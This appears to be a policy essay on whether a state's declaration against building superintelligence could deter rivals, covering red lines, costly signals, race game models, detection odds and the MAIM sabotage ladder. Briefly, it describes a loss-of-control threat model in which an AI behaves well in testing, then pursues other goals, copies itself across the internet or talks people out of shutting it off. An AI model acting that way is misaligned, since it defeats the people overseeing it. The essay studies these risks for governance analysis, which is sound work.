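# Could a National Declaration Against Building Superintelligence Deter Rivals? Red Lines, Sanctions and Covert Development

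## What a declaration against superintelligence would say and do

Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, though several large companies say they are trying. A government that wanted to stop them, at home and abroad, could declare that it will not build superintelligence and will act against anyone who does. Whether this would deter a rival state depends partly on exactly what the government promises and threatens, and partly on how the rival interprets the declaration.

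The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, are the two states whose choices matter most. The other main actors are the companies themselves, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, and a group of mostly European governments that want binding rules. More than twenty national leaders called for such rules in September 2026, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the call, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026).

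### Why a government might want to stop

One reason for a state to make such a declaration is fear of losing control of its own project. Developers train an AI system by rewarding outputs that look right, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that this could lead to a loss of control because training shapes what a system does but leaves open why, so a system that behaved well in testing might pursue something else once in use. If it were also far cleverer than its makers, it could copy itself across the internet or talk people out of switching it off. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, forty percent of AI researchers put the chance of some kind of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher.

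The other reason is fear of a rival's project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for one state's ability to get its way indefinitely, across every form of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sketches how AI might confer it by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Nuclear weapons would then no longer protect their owner. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Patell and Guest also think the advantage may prove impossible, but they worry that a frightened government might start a preventive war anyway.

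Fear of losing control gives a government reason to stop, but fear of a rival makes stopping alone unattractive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, so they want a halt that covers every country.

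### Four different acts

People use the word "declaration" for at least four things, and each asks something different of a rival.

The simplest declaration is a renunciation, a state's public commitment not to build something itself. It places no demands on other states, so although the government may hope that others will follow, a rival can keep building. How much the state sacrifices depends on what it renounces. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, favour a unilateral ban on ASI itself because they think no country could control it. They oppose unilaterally giving up its "precursors", especially compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Armies, laboratories and software firms also depend on this compute. But a state that renounces ASI and keeps every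 precursor gives its rivals very little visible evidence of its restraint.

A warning tells other states not to build superintelligence and threatens them if they do, but the state that issues it can continue its own work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system of mutual warnings, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state has to renounce AI development. Each power deters its rivals from bidding for AI dominance because it can disable such a bid by cyberattack or by striking data centres.

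With conditional restraint, a government offers to stop if its rivals also stop and, in most versions, let others check that they have. Leahy and Alfour want agreements whose terms take effect only once enough states have joined, so that no country has to take what they call a "leap of faith". Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The drawback of waiting for enough partners is that no country has to stop in the meantime.

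Finally, a government can write the ban into domestic law. Such a law binds companies and researchers at home, not foreign governments, but it gives those governments evidence that the declaration is sincere. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A promise from the White House would carry little weight in Beijing if American firms kept trying to build superintelligence. The ban can also cover the state. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for Britain, binds the Crown as well as private firms. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, wants Britain to start with a domestic ban and then gather a coalition. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bans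 in 2026. The British government does not think a ban is the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

A government that declares it will neither build superintelligence nor let others build it makes a promise and a threat, and both have to be believable at the same time.

### How threats and promises work

The Center on Law and Security (2015) defines deterrence as influencing what an adversary expects to gain and lose from an act so that he does not commit it. The two main forms are punishment and denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties after the act. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) gives the military example of a tripwire force, a small body of troops placed in harm's way so that an attack on them sets off retaliation. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Swan's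 *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares it to securing a car, since a thief who sees an alarm and an empty back seat will probably try another car.

A red line is a stated limit on someone else's conduct, backed by a threatened response. For example, a parent might tell a teenager that she will lose the car keys if she comes home after midnight. This is a good red line because midnight is unambiguous.

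Every threat also needs an assurance, a believable promise that a party that complies will be neither punished nor exploited. The political scientist Reid Pauly, speaking to Harvard's Belfer Center, used an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling: "Stop or I'll shoot" implies that the person who stops will not get shot. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly finds that strong states prevail by coercion only a third of the time, and argues that coercion often fails because the target expects punishment whatever it does. With superintelligence, exploitation matters at least as much as punishment, because a rival that stops wants to know that the declaring state has really stopped too.

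Credibility is the degree to which others believe that a state will keep a promise or carry out a threat. Because a government can make a speech without meaning it, governments look for costly signals, which are acts that a state would be unwilling to take unless it intended to follow through. Patell and Guest give the example of mobilising troops in a crisis, which is costly enough to persuade the other side that the government is serious.

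Almost every proposal mentions two economic tools, sanctions and export controls. Sanctions are economic or financial penalties meant to change or punish another party's conduct, like those that Western governments imposed on Russia over Ukraine. They work mainly as punishment, but they also need an assurance. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Western governments must eventually promise to lift the penalties if Moscow concedes. Export controls are legal limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad, and governments use them mainly to deny others a capability. They can cover software as well as hardware. In 2026, according to an opinion piece in Persuasion, the Trump administration used them to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos, and Anthropic had to disable both models.

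### What a rival would have to believe

For a declaration to change a rival's conduct, five things have to hold:

1. The rival understands the line, and so knows which activities would cross it.
2. It believes that the declaring state will keep its own promise, both by not building ASI and by leaving a compliant state alone.
3. It expects others to see a breach.
4. It expects a response to that breach, soon enough to matter.
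5. Given all this, it prefers to comply.

A threat weakens quickly when detection and response are uncertain. Let *p* be the chance that anyone notices a breach, *q* the chance of a response to a noticed breach, *C* the harm that response does to the rival, and *G* what the rival gains by building. If the response punishes the rival but doesn't remove the gain, the threat deters when *p* × *q* × *C* is greater than *G*. With *p* and *q* both at one half, the harm must be more than four times the gain. If the response also stops the project, the rival loses the gain too, so at the same odds the harm need only exceed three times the gain. This assumes that somebody can still punish the rival. If success would put the rival beyond reach, the threat of a response after the project has finished would not deter it.

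AI makes every part of this chain harder, starting with drawing the line, because the drafters of bans do not agree on what superintelligence is. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, a level that a few researchers think AI has already reached. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. ControlAI's definition for Britain covers systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Nobody could safely test a finished system against either of these last two definitions. In a House of Lords exchange that appears in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the British government's position was that both the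 definition and the feasibility of superintelligence remain open to debate. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would call all AI "super intelligence", RTL Today reported. A foreign leader who warned Washington against building superintelligence would therefore be using the official American name for AI that hundreds of millions of people already use.

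Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a thing can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That seems right, but it does not help anyone write the definition. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding things that inspectors can measure, such as a training run above a set number of arithmetic operations (a training threshold), and by presuming that anyone who breaks the limits without permission is trying to build ASI. These limits are clear, but they are set well below the point of danger and also rule out useful work. Scher and colleagues also concede that ASI is "a moving target", and that developers might switch to new methods that a narrow definition missed.

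The declaring state's own promise is hard to believe because the state would keep most of what it needs to break it. Chips and engineers have ordinary uses, and anyone who holds a trained model's files can copy them. Patell and Guest describe two further problems with a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. First, the sacrifices a state will make to keep its word now are weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power within reach. Second, its leaders may be replaced or change their minds. Both problems also apply to a promise not to build superintelligence, and they get worse as the technology comes closer.

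It is less clear whether others would detect a breach. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. A covert project, meaning AI development that a state or company hides from other states or from inspectors in breach of a commitment, could also become harder to detect as methods improve. Leahy and Alfour cite figures from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 at the time and that training its equivalent now costs about $73. Part of that fall reflects better chips, so it overstates the progress in methods, but falling costs still make inspection harder. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier development still takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can locate and track. Both claims can be true for a time, since inspectors have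 chips to look for today but may have less to look for each year.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China responding with war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the Cuban missile crisis shows how much risk a government will run when it fears a decisive shift in power. Milder responses, such as penalties on chips or data centres, would also harm ordinary trade and research, including in the country imposing them, because these inputs have many uses. The MIRI Technical Governance Team is more hopeful, arguing that a coalition in control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter states that stayed outside. That may well be true for a small state, but it is much less obvious for China or the United States, and the argument relies on both being members.

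Whether a rival wants to build superintelligence depends heavily on what it thinks superintelligence would do. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that any state that understood the danger would want to join a ban for the sake of its own survival. It adds that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies. This comparison supports the argument less than it seems to, because North Korea did build the weapons, in defiance of international law, and a declaration against superintelligence would have to prevent states from building it. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would see it as a prize. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might even accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were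 falling behind.

It is also unclear how much China wants superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that Beijing is racing to build it, and they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. Leahy and Alfour point to Alibaba, which openly pursues superintelligence. A nervous rival may not distinguish a company's ambition from government policy.

No state has faced this exact case, so the evidence has to come from cases and studies that each address part of the question. Past red lines bear on whether rivals understood a limit and believed the threatened response would come. The records of states that gave up a weapon before their rivals did can show whether other states trusted them or followed. The most direct evidence on detection comes from technical estimates of the chips, electricity and staff a hidden project would need, which can be checked against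 the history of secret weapons programmes. Statistical studies of sanctions and the record of controls on AI chips bear on whether a response comes and whether it hurts enough to change a decision. Game models can be used to work out what a state would prefer given certain beliefs, but they cannot supply those beliefs, so outsiders have to rely largely on what governments say in public. Only the work on chips and hidden data centres, along with recent government statements, concerns AI directly. Much of the rest comes from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where violations were sometimes far easier to recognise, as with a nuclear test.

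## What deterrence theory and game models predict

Deterrence theorists want to know why adversaries believe some threats and ignore others. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that nations have bluffed, and have also made sincere threats but changed their minds when it was time to act. Nobody doubted Churchill when he said that the British would fight on the beaches, because people expect a country to defend its own soil. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was a matter of policy, and it is harder to convince an adversary of threats of that kind.

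A threat against a foreign superintelligence project is closer to Britain's promise to go to war over Poland than to its vow to fight on its own beaches. The data centre would be in another country, the harm would lie in the future, and the government that made the threat might decide when the time came that a war would be worse. Schelling thought many territories were not worth a war, especially one that could get out of hand, and a rival could easily conclude that stopping a training run was not worth one either. The exception would be a threat from a government that sincerely expected a foreign superintelligence to end its existence, since that would resemble self-defence. A state that wants others to believe its red line therefore first has to convince them that it believes in the danger.

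### Why simple limits hold better

Schelling also asked which limits adversaries manage to keep. The European armies of the Second World War had gas but did not use it against each other. In a passage from *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he argued that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 could not explain this by itself. Both sides could keep the agreement if they chose, but only the threat of gas in return enforced it. It also helped that "no gas" is a simple limit, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and under what circumstances. Armies could have allowed gas only against soldiers, or only for defenders, but without talking, neither side could have known which limit the other had in mind.

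*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the general reason. Rivals who cannot bargain openly tend to settle on whatever solution stands out to both of them, now called a focal point. One appendix applied this to nuclear weapons. A small nuclear weapon may do little more damage than a large conventional bomb, but everybody can tell the two apart, so the line between them can hold where a limit on explosive power might not. In a preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) was thankful that the appendix was not out of date, since nobody had used an atomic weapon since Nagasaki.

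"No superintelligence" is a less clear-cut rule than "no gas" because AI improves by degrees, while a shell either contains gas or doesn't. A training threshold sets a line, but a government that wants to go slightly past it can always argue for a slightly higher number. A round number at least gives both sides a conspicuous line to defend. A ban on all new frontier models would leave the least to argue about, but it would also require giving up the most.

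### What would make a renunciation believable

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by making a commitment that would lose them support at home if they broke it (an "audience cost", which Fearon had analysed in 1994). Or they can sink costs by paying up front for something expensive, such as mobilising troops. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilising does both at once, because a government pays for it whatever happens and also improves its odds in a war. In a model with both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

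A government that renounced superintelligence could commit itself through a statute, repeated public promises or a treaty that lets foreigners inspect its data centres. The strength of these commitments depends on who would be angry if the government broke them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. Their doubt concerns a promise not to use powerful AI against other states, and seems weaker for a promise not to build superintelligence. If most voters fear the technology for their own sakes, as polls suggest, they would have reason to punish a leader who built it.

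Slantchev also describes a common view that democratic leaders can signal more credibly because they face open opposition at home. On that view, an American renunciation would be more credible than a Chinese one, and Beijing would have to add credibility in some other way, perhaps by admitting inspectors. Foreign audiences are a weaker check on either country because they punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, and a state that had just acquired overwhelming power might not need their cooperation.

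A renunciation would also involve sunk costs, including cancelled data centres, lost sales and researchers who leave, possibly for the rival. Patell and Guest consider such present sacrifices weak evidence, because a state that secretly means to dominate others has even more reason than an honest one to avoid a preventive war while it prepares. It would therefore make any sacrifice that an honest state would make. Costs that a state pays in instalments, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, have the same weakness.

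Scrapping chips would waste money, but like mobilisation, it would also change what the state can do next. A government that has dismantled its largest clusters needs time to rebuild them, and others may notice. This seems the most promising kind of signal, but it is expensive for honest governments too. Unlike mobilisation, which a country that intends to fight needs anyway, destroying chips gives a country that intends to stop nothing in return. Some sincere governments would therefore refuse to scrap their chips, so a rival could not learn much from a refusal.

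Patell and Guest also suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its word. This has few precedents, and the deposit would have to be worth more to the state than whatever it hoped to gain from superintelligence. A sum that looks large today might be trivial if AI brought enormous economic growth.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). One of their examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. Such signals are noisy, partly because companies' motives may differ from their governments', as CSET notes. A foreign analyst who saw an American laboratory abandon a training run could take it for government policy or for a technical failure.

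### How likely detection has to be

A rival that believes the threat may still decide that cheating is worth the risk. The simple test earlier left out the possibility that a state is punished even if it complies. Including it changes the result, because a state that might be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating.

Suppose a rival is considering a covert project. If it escapes detection, it gains *G*. If others catch it, they stop the project and impose a penalty *P*. Let *p* be the chance that they do so, which combines the earlier chances of detection and response in one number. Let *q* now stand for the chance that others impose the same penalty on a rival that has complied, because they misread the evidence or never intended to leave it alone. Cheating is then worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pP* on average, and complying is worth −*qP*. The rival complies when complying is worth more, which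 rearranges to:

(*p* − *q*)*P* > (1 − *p*)*G*

The units are arbitrary, because only the ratio of the gain to the penalty matters.

| Gain (*G*) | Penalty (*P*) | Chance of wrongful punishment (*q*) | Chance of detection needed (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 67% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.3 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 67% |

The penalty's deterrent effect depends on how far *p*, the chance that a violator is punished, exceeds *q*, the chance that a compliant state is punished. If the two are equal, even an enormous penalty deters nobody, because a rival is just as likely to be punished if it complies. In Pauly's explanation for failed coercion, the target expects punishment whatever it does, which corresponds to a high *q*. A state can therefore strengthen its red line without new sensors or missiles by making it more believable that it will not punish a compliant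 rival.

If the rival thinks the gain is unlimited, the required chance of detection approaches 100 percent, which no inspectors can offer. A penalty on the same scale, such as a war that the rival might not survive, would lower that chance, to 50 percent if the penalty equaled the gain and *q* were zero. But Schelling thought threats of that kind were hard to make credible.

The gain can also be negative. Suppose a rival values a superintelligence under its control at 1,000 and sees a 15 percent chance of losing control, an outcome it values at minus 10,000. Its expected gain is 850 minus 1,500, or minus 650, so it would comply without any threat. Sanctions raise *P*, while evidence that nobody can control superintelligence lowers *G*. When the gain is huge, lowering it matters far more than raising the penalty. With a gain of 1,000, doubling the penalty from 50 to 100 only reduces the required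 chance of detection from 95 to 91 percent.

A government may build superintelligence even if it believes doing so is dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. A government that cared only about its own survival would build. But the gain from building depends on what the other side will do. If a Chinese renunciation cut the 20 percent chance to 5 percent, the same government would prefer to stop.

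### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race but sets out the case for one fairly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field.) The case assumes that somebody can build AGI soon and that whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage. It also assumes that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or probably will. Supporters add that reaching AGI early would bring cures and economic growth sooner. They also argue that slowing AI would slow safety research, because researchers learn most from the most capable models. If all this is right, a country that stops gives up a great deal and gains little safety, because it still faces the danger from AGI built abroad.

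*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes opposing views on whether a faster race would make the world more stable. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks haste is the danger, because companies and countries cut corners on safety to get ahead. By Kreps's argument, a declaration that slowed development would increase the danger by lengthening the period before AGI, unless inspections also made states more certain of what their rivals have.

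Supporters of racing describe what game theorists would call a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. In their account, racing alone is worse than stopping together for three reasons. An ASI that could defeat the American military would also be a mortal threat to America if it escaped control. A race could provoke a war before anyone finished. Even a successful project would give a few people power over their own government.

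The table gives illustrative payoffs for one side. Stopping is that side's better choice only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also stop is higher than the threshold in the last column. The table swaps Katzke and Futerman's printed payoffs for racing alone and stopping alone, because their argument requires them the other way round.

| Version | Both stop | Race alone | Both race | Stop alone | Confidence needed to stop |
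|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Same game with a smaller prize (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty, and then only a tie |
| Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |

A declaration would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma unless it came with penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In the trust dilemma, it only has to make the rival moderately confident that the declaring state will not build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman consider a public statement a weak commitment device, and they do not think any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. A declaration could still change what the rival expects the declaring state to do.

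Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AGI may not bring a decisive advantage, which makes the prize smaller, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on those numbers racing is never worse than stopping, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case therefore depends on two further claims, that cooperation has benefits of its own and that a state which holds back makes its rival much less likely to race. They support the second claim with the sensible point that racing can convince an opponent that it has to race too. They take no position on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race regardless.

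Other modellers' results also depend on what they include. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two games in one model that includes states' beliefs about costs and timing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a series of race games and finds that conditions for cooperation can then appear.

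### How hostility and information change a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race, which was about how carefully the competitors would work. Each team is given a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

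The formulas give a 50 percent risk of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk, because neither then gains enough from beating the other to justify cutting corners on safety.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk rises when teams know each other's capabilities. It goes from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams are fully hostile, and from zero to 42 percent if they are half as hostile, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Inspectors checking a promise of restraint could easily reveal how close the race was, which might raise the danger if the promise later broke down. However, no team can stop in this model, so it cannot show whether the promise would hold.

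Inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this risk to be manageable for ASI because they think an ASI project would look different from most civilian AI work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into both.

### When the leader stops and the laggard does not

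Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a leader and a laggard each choose between racing and pausing. Five quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's lead, and is zero in a tie.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, *C*, is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. At *C* = 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
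- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what ASI requires. When it is high, a lead counts for less.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

The 15 percent is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys, including one in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale.

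Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Above its cooperation threshold, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral threshold, it pauses even if its rival races. If a state would win with probability *w* when both make the same choice, and *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, the thresholds are:

Cooperation: *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × (1 − *w*) − 1

Unilateral: *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *w*) − 1

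The value of *C* determines which of four "worlds" the two states end up in. Both pause in Safe Harmony and both race in Preemption. In Trust, each does whatever it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, the outcome a government considering unilateral renunciation has most reason to fear.

An example of Subversion has a lead of 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 2. The leader wins 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice. Its thresholds are −0.38 and 1.35, so at a cost of 2 it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard's are 3.56 and 16.4, so it races whatever the leader does. The expected payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

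| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader's pause has two opposing effects on the laggard. It removes much of the fear of losing, but it also raises a racing laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. While the leader races, the laggard will race too unless losing control is more than 16 times as bad as winning is good. Once the leader pauses, that threshold falls to 3.6. If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good (*C* = 2), the laggard still races because of its better chance of winning. If it is five times as bad (*C* = 5), the laggard was racing mainly out of fear of losing, so it stops when the leader does.

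A promise can matter even more when the two sides are level. Each state pauses if its rival pauses once *C* passes 1.6, but it keeps racing if its rival races until *C* reaches 8.9. Between those values, the states could both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other.

Even in the example where the laggard carries on, the leader reduces the chance of catastrophe by stopping alone. The chance falls from 15 percent when both race to about 6 percent, because the careful leader still wins most of the time.

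That last result also shows a problem with applying the model to a renunciation. A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so its pause is only a promise to build superintelligence carefully. If the leader gave up ASI altogether, the laggard would have no competitor. It would then have a strong reason to build but no reason to rush, since building carefully would bring a certain payoff of 1, against 0.55 for hurrying. The model assumes that careful building is perfectly safe, which supporters of a ban would dispute. If it isn't safe, the laggard's decision again depends on whether it expects to gain or lose by building.

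The outcome also depends on the other numbers. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the laggard's cooperation threshold from 3.56 to 1.57, and cutting the winner's advantage to 0.6 lowers it to 1.74. In either case, the laggard would pause along with the leader at *C* = 2. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent, the threshold would rise to 5.9, even though racing would also bring a smaller boost in speed.

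A cost of 2 also seems low for an outcome that might include human extinction. A government that valued survival far above any strategic prize would pause on its own, so in this model a race requires leaders who discount the catastrophe or think it unlikely. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion surveys, safety summits and new government institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. None of this evidence measures the value that leaders in Washington or Beijing would assign to *C*.

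### What a halted leader can still threaten

All these models treat the race as a single decision, but a pause lasts months, during which a rival can gain ground. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the pause month by month and, unlike the simpler games, assumes that a follower learns from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, double Scher and colleagues' rough figure. The six and 12 months are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project's forecasters, and the 81 percent is calculated from them rather than from data on how much Chinese firms learn from American ones.

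In this scenario, a year's pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, nearly as much as a year's pause by both countries, which cuts it to 27 percent. The leader cannot pause alone for longer than a year without letting the follower overtake it, whereas a mutual pause can continue. These figures assume that the danger ends once either country safely completes its project. If the follower's project continues and remains dangerous after that, even a two-year mutual pause leaves the risk at 79 percent, compared with 7 percent under the original assumption.

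Gan then asks what would keep two countries in an agreement to pause, and finds that a 32 percent chance of detection could be enough. This is the same compliance inequality with different numbers. Each side gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from an undetected breakout and 1.0 if its rival catches it and restarts the race. The gain from cheating is 0.7, and the penalty, which is just the loss of the agreement, is 1.5. Gan says the values behind these payoffs are not based on evidence. A government that believed a breakout would bring permanent world dominance would put the gain much higher. Although a 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating worse than complying on average, 68 percent of attempts would still go undetected.

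The threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan shows that a country will restart only if the power it would recover is worth more than the extra cost and the extra risk of catastrophe. A state that renounced superintelligence as uncontrollable would fail this test, because everyone would know it did not want to resume. So would a state that had scrapped its chips to prove its sincerity. The more convincing an unconditional renunciation is, the less the state can deter a rival by threatening to race again, and the more it has to rely on sanctions, export controls or force. Armies that held gas as a deterrent, by contrast, kept the means to retaliate.

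A conditional promise keeps the threat to restart, but that threat weakens over time. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a follower that secretly resumed work could catch up. In Gan's scenario, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Voluntary cooperation lasts until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to about month 32, while doubling the cost prevents it from the start.

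### If the two sides believe different things

The two-state models all treat each country as a single decision-maker, and most assume that both sides view the danger the same way. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that leaders also respond to domestic politics, and that an American president, who faces an election every four years, may care more about the next one than about the long run. Companies also have their own reasons to race. Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to make a stable pause less likely, in line with most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues studied.

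Different beliefs about risk can undo a pause that would otherwise hold. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two evenly matched states that both put *C* at 5 can pause together. If one of them puts it at 1 instead, that state races whatever the other does. The cautious state then races too, because it would pause against a racing rival only if it put *C* at 8.9 or more. A promise by the cautious state would not change this outcome. The cautious state would have to change its rival's mind about the risk or the prize.

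Fearon thinks superintelligence would not overturn nuclear deterrence. If so, the loser's nuclear arsenal would still protect it, which would make the winner's advantage smaller and make it easier for both sides to stop racing. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon and Kreps, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a mistaken fear of losing could keep a race going.

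## Threatening to disable a rival's project

Fear of losing can keep a race going, but it might also stop one if each side expected to be attacked before it could win. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known proposal for using threats to deter rivals from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

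Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state watching its rival approach superintelligence. The state's survival is at risk whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it, so the state will disable the project rather than wait. The rival can foresee this, so it has less reason to build superintelligence. They call this the "default regime" because they think the United States and China are already in this position. It needs no treaty, since large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.

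Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But neither country has nuclear weapons, and a strike on American or Chinese soil would be far riskier. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

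### The ladder of attacks

The proposed responses form a ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage that slows a project without revealing who is responsible. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They want each government to know the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

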